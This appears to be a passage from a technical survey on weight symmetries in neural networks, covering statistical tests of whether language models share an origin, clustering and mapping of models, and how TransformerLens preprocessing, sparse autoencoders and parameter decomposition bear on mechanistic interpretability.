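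If model B is independent of A, there is no reason to expect B to be closer to A than to A's reordered copies. The test measures the distance from B to A and to, for example, 99 random reorderings of A. If A is the closest of the 100, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that independent models would produce this result 1% of the time. The test requires no retraining, and the p-value is valid whatever B's developers did.

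Getting a p-value of one in a billion this way would take a billion reorderings, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a faster test. It uses an assignment algorithm to pair each hidden unit of A with the most similar available unit of B, then checks whether paired units occupy the same positions in their layers. Related models give nearly the same order. For independent models the order is random, and with 11,008 units per layer, as in Llama-7B, its rank correlation with the original order is typically about 0.01. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

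Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 share an origin. The tests identified all 69. The table shows some comparisons with Llama-2-7B. The output divergence is the logarithm of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, so lower values mean more similar outputs.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Shared origin? | Output divergence (log) | p-value, Euclidean distance | p-value, unit matching |
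|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (first generation) | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Orca-2-7B | Yes | −10.34 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The first-generation Llama's outputs are closer to Llama 2's than those of any Llama 2 descendant in the table, although its weights are unrelated. Llemma, by contrast, had about 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used in Llama 2's original training. Its outputs had moved away from its parent's, but its weights were still enough to identify its origin.

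Xu and co-authors had earlier found raw Euclidean distance unreliable for this purpose, because related models were sometimes farther apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that comparing with shuffled copies corrects for differences in scale. Suppose a parent's weights have norm 10 and further training multiplies them all by 2.2. The child is then 12 away from its parent, while an unrelated model of norm 5 is only about 11.2 away. But the child is about 24 away from a shuffled copy of its parent, about twice its distance from the parent itself, while the unrelated model is about 11.2 away from both.

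Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters on the same dataset, with different random starts and data orders. At four checkpoints, the p-values from four tests ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, about as expected for unrelated models, so similar training alone did not make these models' weights look related. Among larger models, the unit-matching test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama-2-70B with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The p-value for Llama-2-70B and Llama-3.1-70B was 0.57.

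A small p-value doesn't reveal which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

### Fingerprints that survive a disguise

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The order of the units then no longer matches the parent's, so both tests above would classify the models as unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for such cases, which uses the gated layers in most recent language models. In these layers, each unit multiplies a gate by a separate linear function of the input, so shuffling the units must move each gate together with its linear function. The test pairs the units of two models once by their gates and once by their linear functions, then checks whether the two pairings agree. Both pairings recover the same shuffle if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, but they are unrelated if the models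 are independent.

This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent Llama pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It can also compare models of different widths. Meta said it made Llama-3.2-3B by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had supplied each of the smaller model's 28. The results also suggested that the hidden units Meta kept were spread evenly through the first layer.

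To simulate a determined adversary, Zhu and colleagues replaced single feedforward layers of Vicuna with randomly initialized ones of twice the width and trained each to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The test still linked every retrained layer to Llama 2. Because these layers started from random weights, the test must be responding partly to the function a layer computes and not only to copied weights. This makes the test harder to evade, but a positive result on one layer could mean that the layer was trained to imitate the parent's layer rather than copied from it. Such training requires access to the parent's internal activations, so the result would still be evidence that the developer had used the parent's weights.

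Another approach is to compare only quantities that the symmetries can't change. HuRef, a method by Zeng and co-authors, does this with products of weight matrices. For two tokens with embeddings eᵢ and eⱼ, one can compute

eᵢᵀ W_QᵀW_K eⱼ

Inserting a matrix and its inverse between the queries and keys leaves this number unchanged. Rotating or reordering the whole residual stream also leaves it unchanged, because the changes to the embeddings and the weight matrices cancel out. Similar products exist for the value and output matrices and for the feedforward layers. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef turns these numbers into an image that people can compare by eye and adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it.

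HuRef is invariant only to the changes its designers considered. Zhu and colleagues describe other transformations that keep it from recognising a derived model. One weak point may be that the formula above omits the normalisation gains, so moving a gain into W_Q and W_K changes the products without changing the model's function.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) showed that invariance matters in practice by shuffling the feedforward units, attention layers and residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A fingerprint that compares weights directly became much less reliable, especially when the residual stream was shuffled. Several methods based on CKA, which compares activations, stayed stable, and so did a method that uses invariant products of weights.

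*SELF* (2025) builds its fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues. Reordering the whole residual stream changed the query and key weights substantially but moved the fingerprint by only 0.005, and other linear changes to the weights moved it by at most 0.026. But a fingerprint that is unaffected by more kinds of change also retains less information. Ito and colleagues found that separately trained image networks have nearly the same singular values. A small distance between singular values therefore proves a shared origin only if unrelated models of the same architecture are clearly farther apart.

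### Clustering models from one base

If models share a base, their weights can also show something about their training data. Gueta and colleagues could group fine-tuned RoBERTa models by dataset because they compared the models' changes from the base instead of their raw weights. Suppose the base has norm 100 and two models have moved from it by 1 in perpendicular directions. Their raw weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, while their changes have a similarity of 0. Subtracting the base removes what the models inherited from it, much as centring removed the offset from the gains.

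A shared base matters because the gradient depends on the starting weights as well as the data. Two runs that start from the same weights and train on the same dataset have similar gradients at first, so their weights move in similar directions. If the runs start from different bases, their hidden units serve different roles, and even identical data would push the weights in unrelated directions.

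Gueta and colleagues also checked whether the clusters reflected the amount of data. They fine-tuned models on samples of 200 to 3,000 examples from nine datasets, and the models still grouped by dataset, not by sample size. The results were mixed for datasets from different domains, such as Twitter posts.

Their other experiments test the converse claim, that models close to one another in this space can do the same things. Five models fine-tuned on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, were connected by a region of good performance. Random weighted averages of the five had a lower loss than the individual models in 88% of comparisons. Moving outside the region soon ruined performance, as did moving the same average distance from the base model in a random direction. The fine-tuned models beat these randomly moved models in 90% of comparisons. Closeness is informative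 here because close models have moved in a similar direction from the same base model.

The same method works on a larger scale for image generators. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) accurately clustered 3,360 small corrections to an image model by artistic style, across 140 styles. LoRA stores each correction as a product of two thin matrices. As in an attention head, different pairs of matrices can give the same product, so one should compare the products and not the separate matrices. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, which does take symmetries into account, also finds that fine-tuned weights contain information about the fine-tuning data.

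Distances between weights can help reconstruct family trees of models. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work by Horwitz and co-authors among the methods for inferring relations between models from their weights. Suppose a parent and its child are 3 apart, and the child and its own child are 4 apart in a perpendicular direction. The grandparent and grandchild are then 5 apart, and linking each model to its nearest relatives gives the correct chain. But distance is symmetric, so the chain fits equally well if the last model came first, or if the middle one was the parent of both others. Horwitz and co-authors determined the direction by also measuring how many extreme values the weights contain, which tends to change steadily during training.

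Weights are particularly easy to compare in federated learning, where devices or institutions train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. Every participant starts each round from the same weights, so the updates are directly comparable. Sattler, Müller and Samek proposed in 2019 to group participants by the cosine similarity of their updates. Suppose the model is f(x) = wx, and the correct answer is 2x for half the participants and 4x for the rest. Training on everyone's data settles at w = 3, where the first group's updates lower w and the second group's raise it. The cosine similarity is 1 within each group and −1 between them, so the server can split the participants and train a model for each group.

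Comparing weights is less reliable when participants train for a long time between rounds, because their weights drift apart for other reasons too. In 2020, Ghosh and co-authors proposed an alternative that avoids this comparison. The server sends out several models, and each participant joins the group whose model has the lowest loss on the participant's own data.

### Collections trained from scratch

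Distances between raw weights are a poor guide to how models were trained unless the models share a common base. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers on five datasets, varying the optimiser, activation function, initialisation and architecture. They point out that two networks trained in the same way can easily be farther apart than two trained differently, because their neurons can be ordered differently (permuted).

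They therefore trained other networks to predict how each classifier had been trained. These networks could identify the dataset, optimiser, activation function and type of initialisation fairly accurately, but not the batch size. Simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of its weights, worked almost as well as a deep network that used all the weights. The dataset was easiest to identify from the first layer, whose filters respond directly to edges in the images, and the optimiser was easiest to identify from the biases.

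Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, contained much of this information, and the initialisation type was the easiest property to recognise from them. The initialisation type is the rule for drawing the starting weights, for example from a normal distribution. It differs from lineage because two networks can follow the same rule without sharing any starting weights.

*Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) uses similar statistics to map 13,000 of these networks. It cuts each network's list of weights into 32 consecutive pieces and makes a 32-bin histogram of each piece, so every network is described by 1,024 numbers, whatever its size. In the map made from these histograms, networks with similar training settings formed distinct clusters, while a map made from the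 raw weights had little structure.

Some neighbours on the map still behaved very differently. Two networks trained on handwritten digits had similar histograms, but one classified 99.0% of the test images correctly and the other 19.6%. Reordering a network's units barely changes its histograms, because they ignore which units each weight connects. For the same reason, scrambling all the weights within each piece would ruin a network's accuracy without changing its position on the map.

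A descriptor can ignore the order of hidden units and still use their connections. For a network with one input and one output, it could be the sum of each hidden unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. Incoming weights of (1, 3) and outgoing weights of (2, −1) give 2 − 3 = −1 whichever unit comes first, and rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the sum either. A single sum is too crude to distinguish most functions, so practical methods learn many such quantities. Han and colleagues list encoders that treat a network as a graph, with units as points and weights as connections, and give the same result however the points are numbered. They also mention probing methods, which avoid the problem of aligning units.

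### Maps built from outputs

A map of models can also use only their outputs, which parameter symmetries don't change. *A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022) represents image classifiers by the probabilities they assign on a fixed set of images. For ImageNet this gives about ten million numbers per model, but a three-dimensional map preserved 80% of the pairwise distances between 2,430 models trained on different parts of the dataset.

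The same work found that one method, which trains a model on many small tasks in turn, followed a path about 40 times as long as ordinary supervised training but reached similar models. Mao and co-authors later extended such maps to many architectures, optimisers and initialisations, and found that training followed a similar low-dimensional path in nearly all cases. Maps of raw weights could not have shown this, because networks with different architectures don't have the same number of weights.

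In 2025, Oyama and co-authors built a similar map of more than 1,000 language models, using the log-likelihood method that Kishino and colleagues later adopted. They subtract each model's average log-probability over the texts from its log-probability for each text. Half the mean squared difference between two models' centered values then approximates the KL divergence between the models. Each model has to process the texts only once, and simple arithmetic then gives the distances between all pairs. Aligning the weights instead would require a separate matching for every pair and would work only for models of the same architecture.

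Maps of outputs and maps of weights can place the same models quite differently. Measurements by Kishino and colleagues suggest that Pythia models trained from different seeds would be closer together on a map of outputs than a typical parent model and its fine-tuned child. On a map of weights, the parent and child would be side by side and the Pythia models far apart.

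## Reading a model's weights: what interpretation can rely on

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network reaches its answers from its weights and activations. They face the same ambiguity as anyone measuring distances between weights, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. A claim about what a model computes should therefore hold for all of these equivalent sets.

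Some common practices break this rule, such as ranking hidden units by the length of their incoming weights. The unit 5·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) has incoming weights of length 5. Multiplying those weights by 100 and dividing the outgoing weight by 100 leaves the unit's output unchanged, but it raises the length to 500 and could move the unit from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The product of the incoming length and the outgoing weight is 25 in both versions, so a ranking by this product obeys the rule.

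Under this rule, if reordering turns unit 12 into unit 40, a claim about unit 12 becomes a claim about unit 40. Networks that compute the same function by different steps, such as the two mirror-image networks for the triangular bump, can also have different explanations. A claim about internal steps therefore needs to hold only under changes that just rename, rescale or rotate internal quantities. A claim that breaks the rule depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, though a claim that follows it can still be false.

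### Preparing the weights

Researchers often simplify a language model's weights before reading them. The `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models, makes four changes by default. Each removes a source of arbitrary variation in the weights without changing the output probabilities of a model with layer normalisation.

| Step | Freedom it removes |
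|---|---|
| Fold normalisation gains and biases into the next layer | Multiplying a gain by a number and dividing the weights that read it by the same number |
| Centre the weights that write to the residual stream | Adding the same number to every entry that a component writes |
| Centre the output matrix | The softmax shift |
| Fold value biases into the output bias | Moving a constant from one bias to the other |

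Folding gains into the weights that follow them matters because the two affect the output only through their product. Gains of (2, 1) followed by weights of (3, 4) have the same effect as gains of (1, 2) followed by weights of (6, 2), and folding turns both weight vectors into (6, 4).

In the second step, centring turns both (3, 1, 2) and (103, 101, 102) into (1, −1, 0). This doesn't change the model's function, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean anyway. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so centring these weights would change the function of a model that uses it, although its gains can still be folded in.

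These steps leave free the order of heads and hidden units, rotations of the residual stream, and the matrices that can be inserted inside each head. An experimental fifth step reduces the freedom inside each head by replacing its matrices with a standard factorisation based on singular values, which leaves only the signs of the directions free if the singular values all differ. TransformerLens leaves this step off by default, so the heads of GPT-2 small normally keep all of their roughly 1.2 million free dimensions. In a model with rotary encoding, the query–key half of the step would generally change the function the model computes. The default steps make a single model easier to read, but the weights of two separately trained models still can't be compared entry by entry.

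### Contributions to a logit

Researchers often split an answer token's logit into contributions to find out which parts of a model push it towards that answer. The final residual stream is the sum of all the components' outputs. If we hold the divisor in the last normalisation fixed, each component adds to the logit the dot product of its output with the token's row in the output matrix.

Suppose component A writes (1, 2) and component B writes (2, 0), and the output rows are (3, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "Rome". Adding (−4, 1) to every output row leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes each component's contribution to each word's logit.

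| Component and weights | Contribution to "Paris" | Contribution to "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B, original | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A, shifted | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B, shifted | −2 | −6 | 4 |

B appears to be the main support for "Paris" with the original weights, but appears to oppose it with the shifted weights. The shift adds the same amount to both logits, so B favours "Paris" over "Rome" by 4 in both versions.

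Centring the output matrix also solves the problem, since it turns each logit into a difference from the average logit. According to the documentation, this step is meant to make components that add something to every logit less misleading. These shared additions can be large in models trained with Adam, because Adam makes the mean row drift. But the average counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including thousands that are never plausible answers, so the difference from one chosen alternative is often a clearer comparison.

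The difference between a component's contributions to two logits can miss part of what the component does. A component that adds 10 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome" and nothing to any other token has a difference of zero, although it may be the reason the model names a city. A large contribution can also mislead if another component cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports hints that some neurons and attention heads clear information from the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read.

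### Why heads are read through products

The individual entries of a head's queries, keys and values have no fixed meaning, because inserting a matrix and its inverse can mix them without changing the output. In a model without rotary encoding, interpretation therefore cannot rely on a claim that the seventeenth entry of a key detects verbs.

Elhage and colleagues instead describe a head by two products. W_QᵀW_K determines how strongly each position attends to each other position, and W_O W_V determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The inserted matrices cancel in both. In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64, the width of the head. With rotary encoding, the first product becomes W_QᵀRW_K, which differs for each distance between positions because the rotation R does.

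The same method works between layers. Multiplying a later layer's input weights by an earlier layer's output weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads. Rotating the residual stream changes both sets of weights but not their product.

### Privileged bases

A layer has a privileged basis if the architecture treats its coordinates separately, so that rotating them would change the function. A layer of ReLU units is an example. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

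Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it along with every matrix that interacts with it leaves the model's output unchanged. A claim that coordinate 447 of the residual stream represents sentiment therefore does not make sense unless it refers to a direction that rotates with the weights. Claims about a single hidden unit do make sense, up to reordering and rescaling.

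Training can still make some coordinates unusual, such as the few with very large values that QuaRot spreads out, but this pattern depends on the particular choice of weights, not on the architecture.

### Expressing weights in vocabulary terms

Two models with the same tokenizer have one set of coordinates in common: the tokens. Multiplying a head's products by the embedding matrix W_E and the output matrix W_U expresses them in these coordinates:

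W_EᵀW_QᵀW_K W_E and W_U W_O W_V W_E

Each entry of the first matrix measures how strongly one token attends to another, and each entry of the second measures how attending to one token changes the logit of another. Elhage and colleagues used these matrices to study small transformers without feedforward layers. For GPT-2, each matrix would have about 2.5 billion entries.

In 2022, Dar and co-authors extended this approach to all the parameters of a transformer. They used it to align the parameters of different models that share a vocabulary and to transfer a fine-tuned classifier to another pretrained model without further training.

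For example, suppose a hidden unit in one model writes (1, 0), and the output rows for "cat", "dog" and "car" are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). In a second model, all these vectors are rotated by 90 degrees, so the unit writes (0, 1) and the rows are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The two units' outgoing weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but both units add 1 to the logit of "cat", 0.8 to that of "dog" and 0 to that of "car". Their effects on the vocabulary are identical because the rotation cancels in the dot products. HuRef's fingerprints rely on the same cancellation.

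This translation shows only a component's direct effect on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and output rows mostly use a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free to carry information between layers. If a unit writes to those other dimensions, its list of tokens may look meaningless even though later layers depend on it.

### Autoencoders trained from different seeds

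Hidden units are well defined, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

An encoder computes the coefficients z, nearly all of which are zero, and the decoder stores the directions d. Each direction and its coefficient make up a feature, which researchers hope represents a single concept. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest coefficients for each input. An older design instead uses ReLU with a lasso penalty.

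In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random seed. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

An autoencoder also has symmetries, which the comparison had to account for. Training fixed the length of each direction at 1, which ruled out rescaling. To account for differences in feature order, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders with an assignment algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

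The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The pairing had already undone any reordering, so the mismatch means that the two autoencoders had found different solutions. The remaining agreement is still far beyond chance, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

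Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments inside longer words. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found.

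A shared seed can make autoencoders look more consistent than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains why other researchers matched features between adjacent layers so well.

### How much consistency is possible

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that well-chosen designs and settings can make features much more consistent. Their TopK autoencoders, with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, scored 0.80. This score can't be compared directly with the 42%, because it is the average cosine similarity between paired features rather than the share of features above a threshold, and because they chose the training settings that maximised it. Still, 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58,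 so their autoencoders probably did agree more. Frequently active features were the most consistent, averaging 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the rarest.

They also draw on a theorem that gives conditions for unique features. If each activation combines at most k features, different combinations never give the same activation, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, then enough data determines the features up to order and scale. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the theorem's guarantee requires about 10³⁶³ examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but real autoencoders don't reconstruct the data perfectly, so the theorem shows only that unique features are possible, not that these autoencoders learn them.

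In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features vary between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. With 64 active features, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

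The individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered nearly the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but each of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The data determined the plane but not the directions within it. This resembles a rotation symmetry, except that autoencoders with different directions generally compute different functions. The researchers accept that other causes may also produce unstable features in real models.

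The autoencoder's design matters too. In the table, "stable" means reappearing in at least 95% of other runs, and "unstable" means reappearing in at most 5%.

| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with lasso penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

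Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the reverse, and their ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active features, which lowered the average consistency. Which design is more consistent therefore seems to depend on the training settings and the measure.

A sparse autoencoder's good reconstruction is not evidence that its features would reappear if it were retrained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. One trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. In the paper's theory, more data leads to the same features only under the separate assumption that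 all the best solutions have the same features.

Interpretation can't rely on plausible explanations alone either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations of the features could still score well, but few of the features were stable.

Data from a single run can help predict which features will recur. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a classifier on six simple statistics. It ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was a feature's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be the most stable.

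*Aligned Training* (2026) reports a change to the training method that makes separate runs more similar. Greater agreement doesn't by itself make features more accurate, since two runs with the same seed would agree perfectly even if their features were inaccurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report how stable features are across seeds, test them by intervening on them, and present them as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

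### Decomposing the weights directly

An autoencoder describes activations but not how the weights produce them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates parameter decomposition with the idea that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, researchers can look for them there. Researchers try to write the parameters as a sum of components, only a few of which the network needs for any one input.

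The sum alone doesn't determine the components. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, can be split into two pieces that each keep only one coordinate of the input, or into two that each keep only the part along one of the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). If every input lies along a coordinate axis, the first split is better because each input needs only one piece. For the input (1, 0), removing the unused piece leaves the output at (1, 0), whereas removing either diagonal piece changes it. If the inputs point equally in all directions, neither split is better.

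Singular value decomposition is a standard way to split a matrix into parts, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that it handles only one layer at a time and can't separate more mechanisms than the matrix has dimensions. The paper proposes attribution-based parameter decomposition, which estimates how much each component contributes on each input and keeps only the largest contributors active. This method needs a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a more practical version that uses rank-one pieces, each the product of one input direction and one output direction. A trained function predicts which pieces matter for each input, and the prediction is tested by randomly removing the others.

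*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search for the most damaging combinations of removals. Testing combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5.

They applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 remained in use, and on average 205 mattered at each position in the text. With all the pieces active, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important ones, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The decomposition therefore misses a good deal of what the model learned.

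Parameter decomposition largely satisfies the invariance rule. If a rotation or an inserted matrix changes the weights, applying the same change to every piece gives pieces that add up to the new weights, and removing any of them has the same effect as before. The size of a piece is less reliable, because multiplying one head's keys by 100 and dividing its queries by 100 makes a key piece look concentrated in that head. This rescaling can't make a zero weight vector nonzero, so it doesn't affect whether a piece acts in several heads.

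Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of the query and key pieces in the first attention layer they studied spanned several heads. They then examined products of query and key pieces, including the rotary rotation for each distance, and tested the most promising pair by removing it. This greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. The computation was spread across the layer, even though one head had looked like the model's specialist for attending to the previous token.

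Runs with different seeds produced only partly similar pieces. The average cosine similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Transcoders, which replace feedforward layers with sparse features, reached 0.81 when trained in the usual way, but that figure compares single vectors, and the decomposition scored about 0.5 on the same comparison. The number of pieces was more reproducible. In four further runs, which used a slightly different counting method, it stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available rose eightfold. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a space of equally faithful decompositions may exist, and they consider faithfulness to the model more important than agreement between seeds.

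### Several circuits for one network

Even a single network with fixed weights can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit (a subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output).

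They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Interpreting the units in each circuit as logic gates gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Starting from an algorithm and searching for units that behave like its intermediate steps didn't give a unique answer either. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

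The number is large partly because a unit's activations can fit more than one logic gate. A unit that adds its two binary inputs outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible input pairs. It acts as OR with a threshold of 0.5 and as AND with a threshold of 1.5. The weights are the same in both cases, so parameter symmetries don't cause this ambiguity.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't make the explanation unique. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

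Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only needs to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. For those who do need one, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Song and colleagues reply that explanations become more useful when their parts can be shown to be stable, even if perfect agreement can't be achieved.

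A stricter test can still show that some explanations are better than others. Suppose units A and B each add 1 to the output when the correct answer is yes, and the network's answer is yes whenever the output exceeds 0.5. Either unit alone is enough to get every answer right, so a test that checks only the answers accepts two different one-unit circuits. But the full network outputs 2 where each one-unit circuit outputs 1, so a test that compares outputs rejects them and accepts only the circuit with both units.
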